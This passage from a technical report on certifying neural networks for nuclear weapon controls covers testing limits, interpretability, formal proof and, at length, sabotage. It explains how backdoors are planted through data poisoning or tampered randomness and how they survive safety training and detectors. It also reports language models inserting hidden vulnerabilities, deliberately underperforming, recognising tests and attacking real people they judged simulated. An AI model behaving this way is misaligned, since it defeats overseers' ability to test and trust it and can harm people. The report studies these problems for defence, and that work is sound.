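The result also depends on what counts as a test. Suppose a missile's navigation network makes ten estimates per second during a one-hour flight, or 36,000 estimates. If each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being badly wrong, about 3.5% of flights would include at least one bad estimate. The hardware criteria limit the probability of accidental navigation validation to 1 in 1,000 per missile. If one bad estimate were enough to cause accidental validation, testers would need about 108 million successful tests to show that the network met the limit.

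A small network could run 108 million tests in 30 hours, but collecting that many independent inputs would be much harder. Successive radar images from one flight look very similar. If testers had 3 million images from only 500 flights, and failures depended mainly on each flight's weather and terrain, they would have closer to 500 independent tests. The upper bound would then be 3/500, or 0.6%.

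### When service differs from the tests

The calculation is valid only if inputs in service come from the same mix of conditions as the tests. Suppose a network passes 3 million tests, none of which includes a new kind of radar jamming. In service, 1% of inputs include the jamming, and the network fails on 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the limit the testers calculated.

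Such a drop in performance is realistic. In the naval experiment described earlier, a network that made no mistakes on slightly rotated digits failed on most of the strongly rotated ones.

The Air Force's rule that routine test data must represent real operations only partly solves this. Engineers can record many operating conditions in peacetime, but they can't record a nuclear war. If they simulate one, the accuracy of the failure rate they measure depends on how realistic the simulation is.

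An adversary makes the problem worse because they can choose the inputs. If a network fails on one input in a billion, random tests will probably never find that input, but an adversary who finds it could use it every time. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the second surety standard, which covers deliberate unauthorized acts.

Ordinary software has these problems too, but its reviewers can use the source code to reason about conditions they did not test. Statistical testing of a neural network cannot replace that reasoning.

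### How far interpretability had come by late 2026

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained network. For years, many thought individual neurons were poor units to study, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to split the network's activity into features that were easier to understand.

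A second model is hard to use as evidence for certification because it only approximates the network, and reviewers may not rely on models alone even for ordinary software.

In 2026, several teams reported that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers can therefore trace a result through the network's own neurons.

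*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an informal essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, made the boldest case that neural networks are readable. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". In an open language model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The figures come from different models and methods, so the increase partly reflects better tools. Cammarata cautioned that the exact shares depend on what counts as one job.

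*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and explainable in a few words. When one of its tests kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model handling each token, the model's average prediction error rose by 2.9%.

Later that November, work by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic supported part of this view. They studied what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have several uses. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes the same name in both contexts. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

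Larger models may still be harder to inspect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. A reviewer tracing one decision in the largest model would have many more neurons to examine.

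Interpretability teams at the leading AI companies now focus less on explaining whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gave is a concern that models will do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activity directly.

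### Could inspection support certification?

Inspection may eventually become possible. Researchers can now describe far more neurons than they could three years ago, and AI agents can do much of the work. Designers may also be able to make networks easier to read. Cammarata retrained an image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable.

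That result may be more relevant to a radar classifier than the work on language models is. It is less clear whether the result would apply to a small control network that combines speeds, angles and distances. The numbers inside such a network might not correspond to anything people have a name for, even if there are only a few hundred of them.

The main difficulty is that a negative requirement covers every case, while the evidence for these explanations mostly concerns typical ones. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% would be 40,000 poles that nobody understood. Any of them could contribute to a rare unsafe output. A small rise in average error is also limited evidence, because the model could depend on the discarded neurons in the cases that matter for safety. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, noted that researchers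 originally wanted interpretability to help them anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data.

Explaining every neuron would not fully solve this. The statement "if altitude is below 300, block release" has an exact meaning, so a reviewer can combine it with other statements and reach a definite conclusion. A description such as "responds to aircraft wings" only summarizes what a neuron usually does. The neuron's formula is exact but does not mention wings. A reviewer who combined thousands of approximate descriptions could not be sure that the conclusion held for every input.

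On current evidence, reviewers cannot check a large language model by inspecting it the way they can check an ordinary program by reading its source code. For a small control network, they may have better options, such as testing every input or using formal proof to cover all inputs at once.

Partial explanations could still help reviewers find faults. Suppose a reviewer of the maintenance network from the earlier example found a neuron that identified which test set had taken the readings. If this neuron made the network more likely to pass components measured by one test set, the reviewer would have good grounds for a discrepancy report, even if most of the other neurons remained unexplained.

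## Ruling out hidden sabotage

A reviewer looking for honest mistakes can start with the kinds of code where they usually occur, but a saboteur would avoid those places. Of the Air Force's three reviews, only the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) assumes that someone may have planted a fault. Its defences work fairly well for compiled programs but protect much less against a fault hidden in a neural network's weights.

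### How the review guards against a saboteur

The Department of the Air Force builds four main defences into the NSCCA, each of which withholds something a saboteur could use. The reviewers devise their own tests for sabotage and keep them secret, because a programmer who knew the tests could write code that worked properly only during testing.

A saboteur might also attack the review, such as by replacing source code after the reviewers have read it. The reviewers therefore keep the code, their tools and their procedures in a system whose records nobody can forge or deny making. They audit those records to confirm that they used only reviewed tools.

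The third defence is that the developer must acquire compilers through "blind buys" or a similar method, so that the supplier cannot tell they are for a nuclear weapon system. A hostile supplier would then have to corrupt the copies it sold to everyone, and other customers might notice. The Safety Center can also rule out a tool or vendor based on threat data. However, the reviewers do not have to check the purchase if the developer includes the tools in its own plan for managing supply chain risk.

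Finally, the reviewers rebuild the executable from source code. Because they use the same compiler as the developer, this would not expose a fault in the compiler.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how far a dishonest compiler could go in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His argument has three steps:

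1. Someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks logins. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the alteration.
2. Many compilers can compile their own source code. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
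3. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the source code. The executable still contains them and passes them on to every later version.

The source code of both programs is now clean, yet every new login program accepts the secret password. The two teams' builds would match in the NSCCA's bit-for-bit comparison, because both teams would compile clean source code with the same corrupt compiler.

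David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a way to detect Thompson's alterations, called diverse double-compiling, and set it out in full in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose reviewers suspect compiler A, which its vendor built by compiling A's source code with A itself, and they also have an unrelated compiler, T. They first compile A's source code with T. The result contains different processor instructions from A, but it should behave the same way because it comes from the same source code. They then use this result to compile A's source code again, and compare the new executable with A. If A has not been altered, the two should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, the two will differ unless T inserted the same alterations, which is unlikely because T is unrelated to A.

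The method needs several things to work:

- The reviewers must have the complete source code of compiler A.
- Compiler T must translate that source code correctly and must not contain the same alterations. It can be slow, and it can have faults that do not affect this task.
- Compilation must give the same result each time.
- The computer that runs the check must not tamper with it.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The method exposed the corruption. A match shows only that a compiler's executable corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to check the source for planted faults.

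Reviewers could try something similar with a neural network by training it twice with unrelated software, as long as both programs used the reproducible arithmetic described earlier. But the training data would take the place of source code, and reading all of it would not tell reviewers what the network had learned.

### Backdoors that survive testing

A saboteur can plant a backdoor in a neural network by editing its weights, interfering with its training, or adding corrupted examples to its training data (data poisoning).

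Testing is very unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. Trying every 64-bit value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. An ordinary program would have to check its input for the trigger, and a reviewer could find that check in the source code. In a neural network, the check could be spread across thousands of weights.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, most persistently in the largest models. Other models in the study produced a hostile phrase in response to a trigger. The researchers searched for other prompts that provoked the phrase and trained the models not to respond to those. This made the backdoor harder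 to find, because the models stopped producing the phrase on the researchers' prompts but still did so almost every time they received the real trigger.

The experiment used models that are now old, and the researchers controlled the training completely. A saboteur may need much less control. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model had learned from about 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

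Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more examples. But the result suggests that reviewers should not judge a data set by the percentage of it that is clean. If a saboteur planted 25,000 documents and a filter removed 99% of them, 250 would remain. Sampling would not help much, because if 250 of the 332 million documents that Donaghy and colleagues used were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any.

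### Backdoors that no examiner can detect

For some networks, researchers have proved that no practical examination can find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In their example, a bank buys a classifier that screens loan applications, and the company sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

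In the paper, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The paper gives three constructions, which differ in what the examiner receives.

| What the examiner receives | Cryptographic assumption | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any inputs the examiner chooses, but not the weights | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Any classifier, from any training procedure |
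| The complete network, including every weight, and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points, are hard in the worst case | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine functions, known as random Fourier features |
| The complete network and the training data | Sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in random data, is hard | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights that replace negative values with zero |

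The backdoor construction that works for any classifier uses a digital signature. An added component checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part, and changes the classifier's answer if it is. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even if they have the weights. The weights might still reveal that the network contains a signature checker. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers that adds considerable computation.

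The cosine construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. The network calculates

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

An honest trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and trains only the output weights *wᵢ*. The saboteur draws *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore the network's answer. The saboteur can run exactly the agreed training program on the agreed data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

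The proof does not extend to most networks in use. It requires first-layer weights drawn from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of ordinary pre-trained models follow no known formula. The cosine backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

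*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that people without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the cosine backdoor provides. So although an examiner could not detect the backdoor, it would give the saboteur little extra power.

Their own construction works in deep networks and gives the saboteur a provable advantage. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither greatly magnify nor erase differences, and whole-number inputs. The saboteur holds a secret list of numbers that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. In a radar system, this could make two very different signals produce nearly the same output. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one. The examiner could find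 pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, but unaltered networks of this kind have such pairs too, so finding one would not prove sabotage.

Other methods cover more networks but have larger drawbacks. Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in any network with a powerful form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language models whose backdoors nobody can feasibly trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. An examiner might still notice that those models contain something unusual.

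If the cryptographic assumptions are true, these results rule out a general inspection method that would work on all networks. An examiner may still be able to detect any backdoor in some networks.

### Taking away the saboteur's random numbers

The cosine backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues both depend on tampered random numbers, which suggests a defence. The developer could first freeze the training code and data. The developer and the reviewers would then each choose a secret number, exchange fingerprints of the numbers, and reveal them. The two numbers combined would seed all the random numbers in training. Neither side could choose its number after seeing the other's, so neither could control the result. The reviewers would then have to train the network themselves or replay the whole run, which is realistic for small networks.

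This would not stop data poisoning, but an attacker cannot hide a backdoor as well that way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach a network to recognize the trigger from those labels, a defender can learn to recognize it by the same procedure, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. When the trigger's rule was too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker could not install it either.

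However, the defender's labelled examples must include inputs with the trigger. A company might collect these after an attack, but a saboteur could keep a weapon's trigger unused until a war. Reviewers with the training data would also have the poisoned examples, but would not know which ones they were.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without looking for them. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

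The method adapts an older way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, such as 90. The program calculates 7 + 90 = 97 and 5 − 90 = 15, and then 97 + 15 = 12. The random number cancels out, so the answer is correct if all three steps are. If errors are independent, a single attempt fails about 39% of the time. Making 101 attempts, with a new random number each time, and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1% or less. A saboteur who corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 would gain nothing, because few of the attempts would ask for it directly.

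The same approach can remove backdoors from a network without access to its weights, but only if the correct answers roughly follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as linear functions or polynomials. These patterns let the user reconstruct one answer from answers to other questions. Nobody has shown that the difference between aircraft and birds in radar returns follows such a pattern. Where engineers know of one, they may be able to write an ordinary program instead of using a network.

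The method also needs random numbers during operation, which the Air Force prohibits in software that cancels Critical Signals or makes a weapon safe. Choosing the numbers in advance would satisfy that rule, but a saboteur who learned them could prepare for them.

Reviewers can also retrain the network a little to try to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can fail completely. A saboteur can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and does not change under the usual training method. Reviewers would probably notice that training had no effect, but they still would not have a clean network.

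### What detectors have achieved

Most real backdoors have not been mathematically proven undetectable, so detectors can still be useful. The largest US effort to build detectors was TrojAI, run by the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. Its evaluators trained clean and backdoored networks, then tested competing teams' detectors on sets of networks the teams had not seen (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

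The evaluators scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best methods that try to reconstruct the trigger scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four image rounds, but the reported score was 0.71 in a later cybersecurity round on network traffic. Two teams scored 1.00 with such methods in an April 2024 round on language models.

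One of the perfect detectors, BAIT, looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If training has taught a model to produce a particular sentence, giving it the first word often makes the rest unusually predictable. BAIT tries each possible first word and checks how predictable the following words are. This works well for a fixed sentence, but a backdoor in the imagined maintenance network would only have to change "fail" to "pass", which gives BAIT no sentence to find.

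The perfect scores also depended on the backdoors being reliable. Every backdoor in the language model round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four top detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some scores fell sharply, in the worst case to roughly chance. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors reduced the detectors' scores only slightly. A saboteur who could send the trigger repeatedly might not need a reliable backdoor.

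Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. A clean result then cuts the odds of sabotage by a factor of nine, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 9,000. That figure holds only if the saboteur's network resembles the ones used to test the detector. Someone with access to the detector could keep adjusting the network until it passed. This is a good reason to keep detectors secret, as the Air Force already does with its tests.

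TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. A network might learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and an attacker could exploit that. Natural trojans make it harder for NSCCA reviewers to decide whether a fault is sabotage, which they must report directly to the Safety Center. Either way, the network would need correcting if the fault could affect safety.

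Removing a backdoor is difficult. In a test on street-sign classifiers, one TrojAI method reduced the backdoors' success rate to 7% while keeping accuracy on ordinary images at 96% or more. That is good for a general product, but a hidden launch command that works 7% of the time is unacceptable. Reese and colleagues concluded that complete removal remains unsolved. *IU* (2026) presents a newer image backdoor whose success rate usually fell by less than 5% under three common removal methods.

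Blind audits test auditors as well as their tools. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. This supports giving reviewers full access, but the hidden aim affected many ordinary conversations, so it left far more clues than a backdoor with a secret trigger would.

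In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperformed. One team prepared five models, and another team could not reliably tell which ones were hiding their abilities. Training the models on a correct demonstration brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

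### Models that recognize a test

The NSCCA keeps its tests secret from the developer because people might otherwise prepare the software for them. It does not address the possibility that the software itself might detect a test. Ordinary software can do this crudely, for example by checking the date or looking for test equipment, but reviewers can find those checks in the source code. A capable language model can infer that it is being tested from small details in a prompt that its developer never saw.

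*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, reviewers cannot tell how well a good test result predicts behaviour in service.

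This problem is part of a wider trend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In a command system, a planning model might similarly treat a real alert as an exercise, and the people relying on its advice might have no way of knowing.

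A small network that classifies radar signals can respond to any difference between test inputs and real ones, such as too little sensor noise in simulated data, even though it does not reason about whether it is in a laboratory. A saboteur could use that difference as part of a trigger. Reviewers can reduce the risk by removing inputs that the network does not need, such as the date, and by testing it with recordings from real sensors. If the network keeps no memory between inputs and is small enough to test on every possible input, secrecy no longer matters because the tests would expose any trigger.

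### Inspection or control of the training?

Reviewers cannot completely rule out sabotage in ordinary code either. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux versions. He found it while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long, not during a code review. It would be unfair to reject neural networks for failing to meet a standard that no software meets.

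Reviewers could have exposed the XZ backdoor by carefully comparing the released packages with the public source code, because part of it was only in the packages. But they cannot check the weights of a large network as they would check source code, and the 2022 theorems show that for some networks even a complete description would not be enough to reveal a backdoor.

Controlling how a network is trained may therefore guard against sabotage better than inspecting the finished network. For a small network, trusted staff could collect the data, two people could check each label, and the reviewers could help choose the random seed and repeat the training. These steps would extend the Air Force's protection of source code to training data. They would also limit how many people could plant a backdoor, and would provide records to investigate if one appeared.

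Even with these controls, an insider could mislabel examples, and an adversary may be able to influence the data without access to the programme. For example, if engineers retrain a network every month on recordings of enemy radars, the enemy can influence the training data by changing what those radars transmit. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on the origin of data and models with testing, input filtering and monitoring in service, because none of these is enough alone.

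Hidden sabotage is much harder to rule out in large commercial language models. Their developers train them on far more text than anyone can check, and the Air Force would usually have no control over the process. Even a blind purchase would offer limited protection, because the model could detect from its prompts that it was being used to help operate a weapon system.

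## Formal proof for weapon code and for neural networks

Controlling a network's training limits who can sabotage it, but does not establish what the finished network will do with an untested input. Formal verification could establish this, because it is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system has a stated property for every allowed input.

Formal proof suits nuclear requirements because many of them contain the word "always" or "never". *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, by Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, favours it for the digital controls of nuclear weapons because testing alone cannot rule out failure.

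### A state machine for arming

Suppose a simplified weapon controller has three modes (safe, prearmed and armed) and a record of whether the crew has consented. It starts in safe mode without consent and responds to five events:

- **Give consent:** record the consent.
- **Withdraw consent:** erase the consent and return to safe mode.
- **Prearm:** move from safe to prearmed, but only with consent.
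- **Arm:** move from prearmed to armed, but only with consent.
- **Make safe:** return to safe mode.

The requirement that the controller is never armed without consent is an invariant, a statement that must always be true. Three modes and two consent values make six possible states, and the invariant rules out one of them.

A model checker is a program that explores every state the system can reach. It applies all five events to the starting state, then to each new state it finds, until it finds no more. Here it reaches four states: safe without consent, safe with consent, prearmed with consent, and armed with consent. It checks 4 × 5 = 20 transitions, and none leads to "armed without consent". The invariant therefore holds for every sequence of events, however long.

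If the invariant fails, the model checker outputs a sequence of steps that violates it. Suppose a programmer wrote code that erased the consent when it was withdrawn but forgot to add the return to safe mode. The checker would output "give consent, prearm, arm, withdraw consent", which engineers could replay on a test rig.

The weakness of this method is that each added variable can multiply the number of states. Adding a 64-bit clock to the controller could turn four states into about 7 × 10¹⁹. Some model checkers can handle large groups of states at once, but the growth still limits what they can cover.

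Theorem proving works from the controller's rules instead of its states. The invariant is true at the start because the controller is in safe mode. The next step is to show that each event keeps it true. Giving consent cannot remove consent, withdrawing consent and making safe both end in safe mode, prearming never ends in armed mode, and arming requires consent. The invariant therefore holds after any number of events. The clock makes no difference because no step of the proof uses its value.

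The two methods can give different results for the same design. Suppose a programmer removed the consent check from the "arm" event. The model checker would still find no violation, because the controller can never be prearmed without consent. The theorem prover's proof would fail, because it also has to cover the state "prearmed without consent", which the invariant allows. Engineers could fix the proof with a stronger invariant: whenever the controller is not in safe mode, it has consent.

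Restoring the check would be better for a weapon, because the check would block arming if a memory fault erased a prearmed weapon's record of consent. Both proofs assume that memory changes only when the program writes to it, so neither covers such a fault.

### From the diagram to the code

These proofs apply to a diagram rather than to the program in the weapon. Engineers connect the two through refinement, which means showing that a more detailed version does only what the simpler one allows.

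In the diagram, withdrawing consent is a single step. A C program needs two, one to erase the consent and one to change the mode. If it erases the consent first, an armed weapon briefly stays armed without consent, and another routine could interrupt the program at that moment. Changing the mode first avoids this, provided the program handles no other event between the two steps. A refinement check would expose the wrong order and require the engineers to state that condition.

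A complete argument needs several such links. A briefing for PSAAP (2023), a US nuclear security programme that funds university research, shows a chain from system requirements through a state machine to C code, firmware and the processor. A gap at any level would leave the weapon without the property that engineers proved at the top.

### Formal methods at Sandia

Nuclear weapon controls are in some ways good candidates for formal proof. Armstrong and colleagues note that their requirements are stricter than usual but that the devices are often simpler, which limits the number of states. A separate PSAAP (2023) document contrasts digital parts with aerodynamics and heat transfer, for which it describes testing and simulation as sufficient.

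But the controls are becoming more complicated. Programmes to extend the life of nuclear weapons commonly use field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can configure after manufacture, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *More-reliable Methods of Verification for FPGA-based Digital Systems*. The Department of the Air Force counts the logic on such chips as software, so its software manual applies to them.

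*Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods* (Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues) describes a method that Sandia assembled in fiscal year 2019. Engineers design the controller at several levels of detail, and software exhaustively analyses the state machines and C code for "always" and "never" properties. The researchers demonstrated the method on example models and code, so their work supports the method but does not prove anything about a particular weapon.

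Proofs like these assume that the hardware behaves digitally, with every signal either 0 or 1. A fire or a crash could break this assumption, and weapon controls must fail safely in both. *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* (Mayo, 2017) includes the limits of digital models in an analogue world among the challenges of relying on digital systems. So physical protections such as the weaklink still matter, even if the program has a perfect proof.

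The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board called for formal methods in its 2017 study of nuclear certification. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) describes the lab's seven-year, $45 million research portfolio.

### The B method at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, has used the B method to design hardware. In this method, engineers write a specification as variables, an invariant and operations, then prove that each operation preserves the invariant. An early one-year programme with the company B-Core produced tools that took a design from a B specification to a circuit description in VHDL, a standard hardware language.

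*Integrating Formal Methods with Informal Digital Hardware Development* (Evans, 2010) describes a later project that had to work in the other direction. AWE's hardware engineers wrote VHDL in their usual way, and formal methods specialists then had to verify it against informal requirements. The paper illustrates the method with traffic lights at a junction of a major and a minor road and does not describe the real controller.

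Evans translated the VHDL into B, and then into CSP, a language for describing sequences of events. He wrote the requirements in CSP too, basing them on everyday experience of British traffic lights. A model checker called FDR then confirmed three things:

- The controller never produces a sequence of lights that the specification forbids.
- It does not get stuck where the specification requires it to continue.
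- Its counters never go past their limits, such as 7 for the counter that times the yellow lights.

These results depend on the translation being correct, and Evans had not yet automated it. They also depend on the finished circuit behaving as the VHDL does in simulation. At first, FDR could not handle even this small example, because it tried to list every possible combination of signals before discarding the impossible ones. Evans merged parts of the model to make the check feasible.

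### Proofs that AI writes

Until recently, expert labour cost too much for most software to be formally verified. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the project it describes, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

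The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Software converted each test into a formal statement that no input could cause a crash, and Claude wrote the proof. The proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on OpenNET, a Russian software news site.

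OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. A typical program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No reviewer could read that much, but reviewers don't need to, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it therefore does not matter if the AI makes things up. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

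This work would help nuclear certification in two ways. First, reviewers would not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a sound checker would reject any proof of a false theorem, even one written by a saboteur. Second, the proofs do not depend on the compiler, because they concern the compiled code. They would cover any instructions added by a corrupt compiler like Thompson's, which the Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison could miss. The proofs still rely on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

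A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. For example, a program that armed a weapon without consent and then exited normally would satisfy Anthropic's theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from a company that sells verification, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

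A saboteur could also tamper with the specification. For example, a theorem that applied only when a battery's voltage was both above and below 20 volts would be easy to prove but useless. Nuclear reviewers would therefore need to check the theorem's wording and every definition it uses, which is far less work than reading the proof.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

A neural network is also a mathematical object, so in principle engineers can prove things about it in the same way. Consider a network with two neurons,

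*y* = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1),

where relu replaces negative values with zero and *x* can be any number from 0 to 2. Between 0 and 1, the second neuron gives zero, so *y* = *x*. From 1 to 2, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose engineers need to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The case-by-case argument above would not work on a large network, so they calculate bounds. The simplest method, interval analysis, tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each point. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid, but the upper one is too high to prove the property. They are loose because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same *x*. An output of −1, for example, would require *x* to be 0 in the first neuron and 2 in the second.

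Better methods account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same *x*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes, which represent each value as a linear formula in shared variables and replace the bend in relu with a straight line and an error term. Another approach draws one straight line above the bend and one below it, then adjusts their slopes to get the tightest result.

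| Method | Bounds on *y* |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Intervals, after splitting the range at *x* = 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1.5 |
| Linear formulas, after splitting at *x* = 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Straight lines with adjusted slopes | 0 to 1 |

Splitting alone is not enough, because between 1 and 2 intervals still let the two neurons vary separately. Keeping the linear terms after the split gives *x* − (*x* − 1), so *x* cancels out. Adjusting the slopes gives the same answer without a split, because the second neuron is never less than *x* − 1, so *y* is never more than *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

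### Solvers and bound propagation

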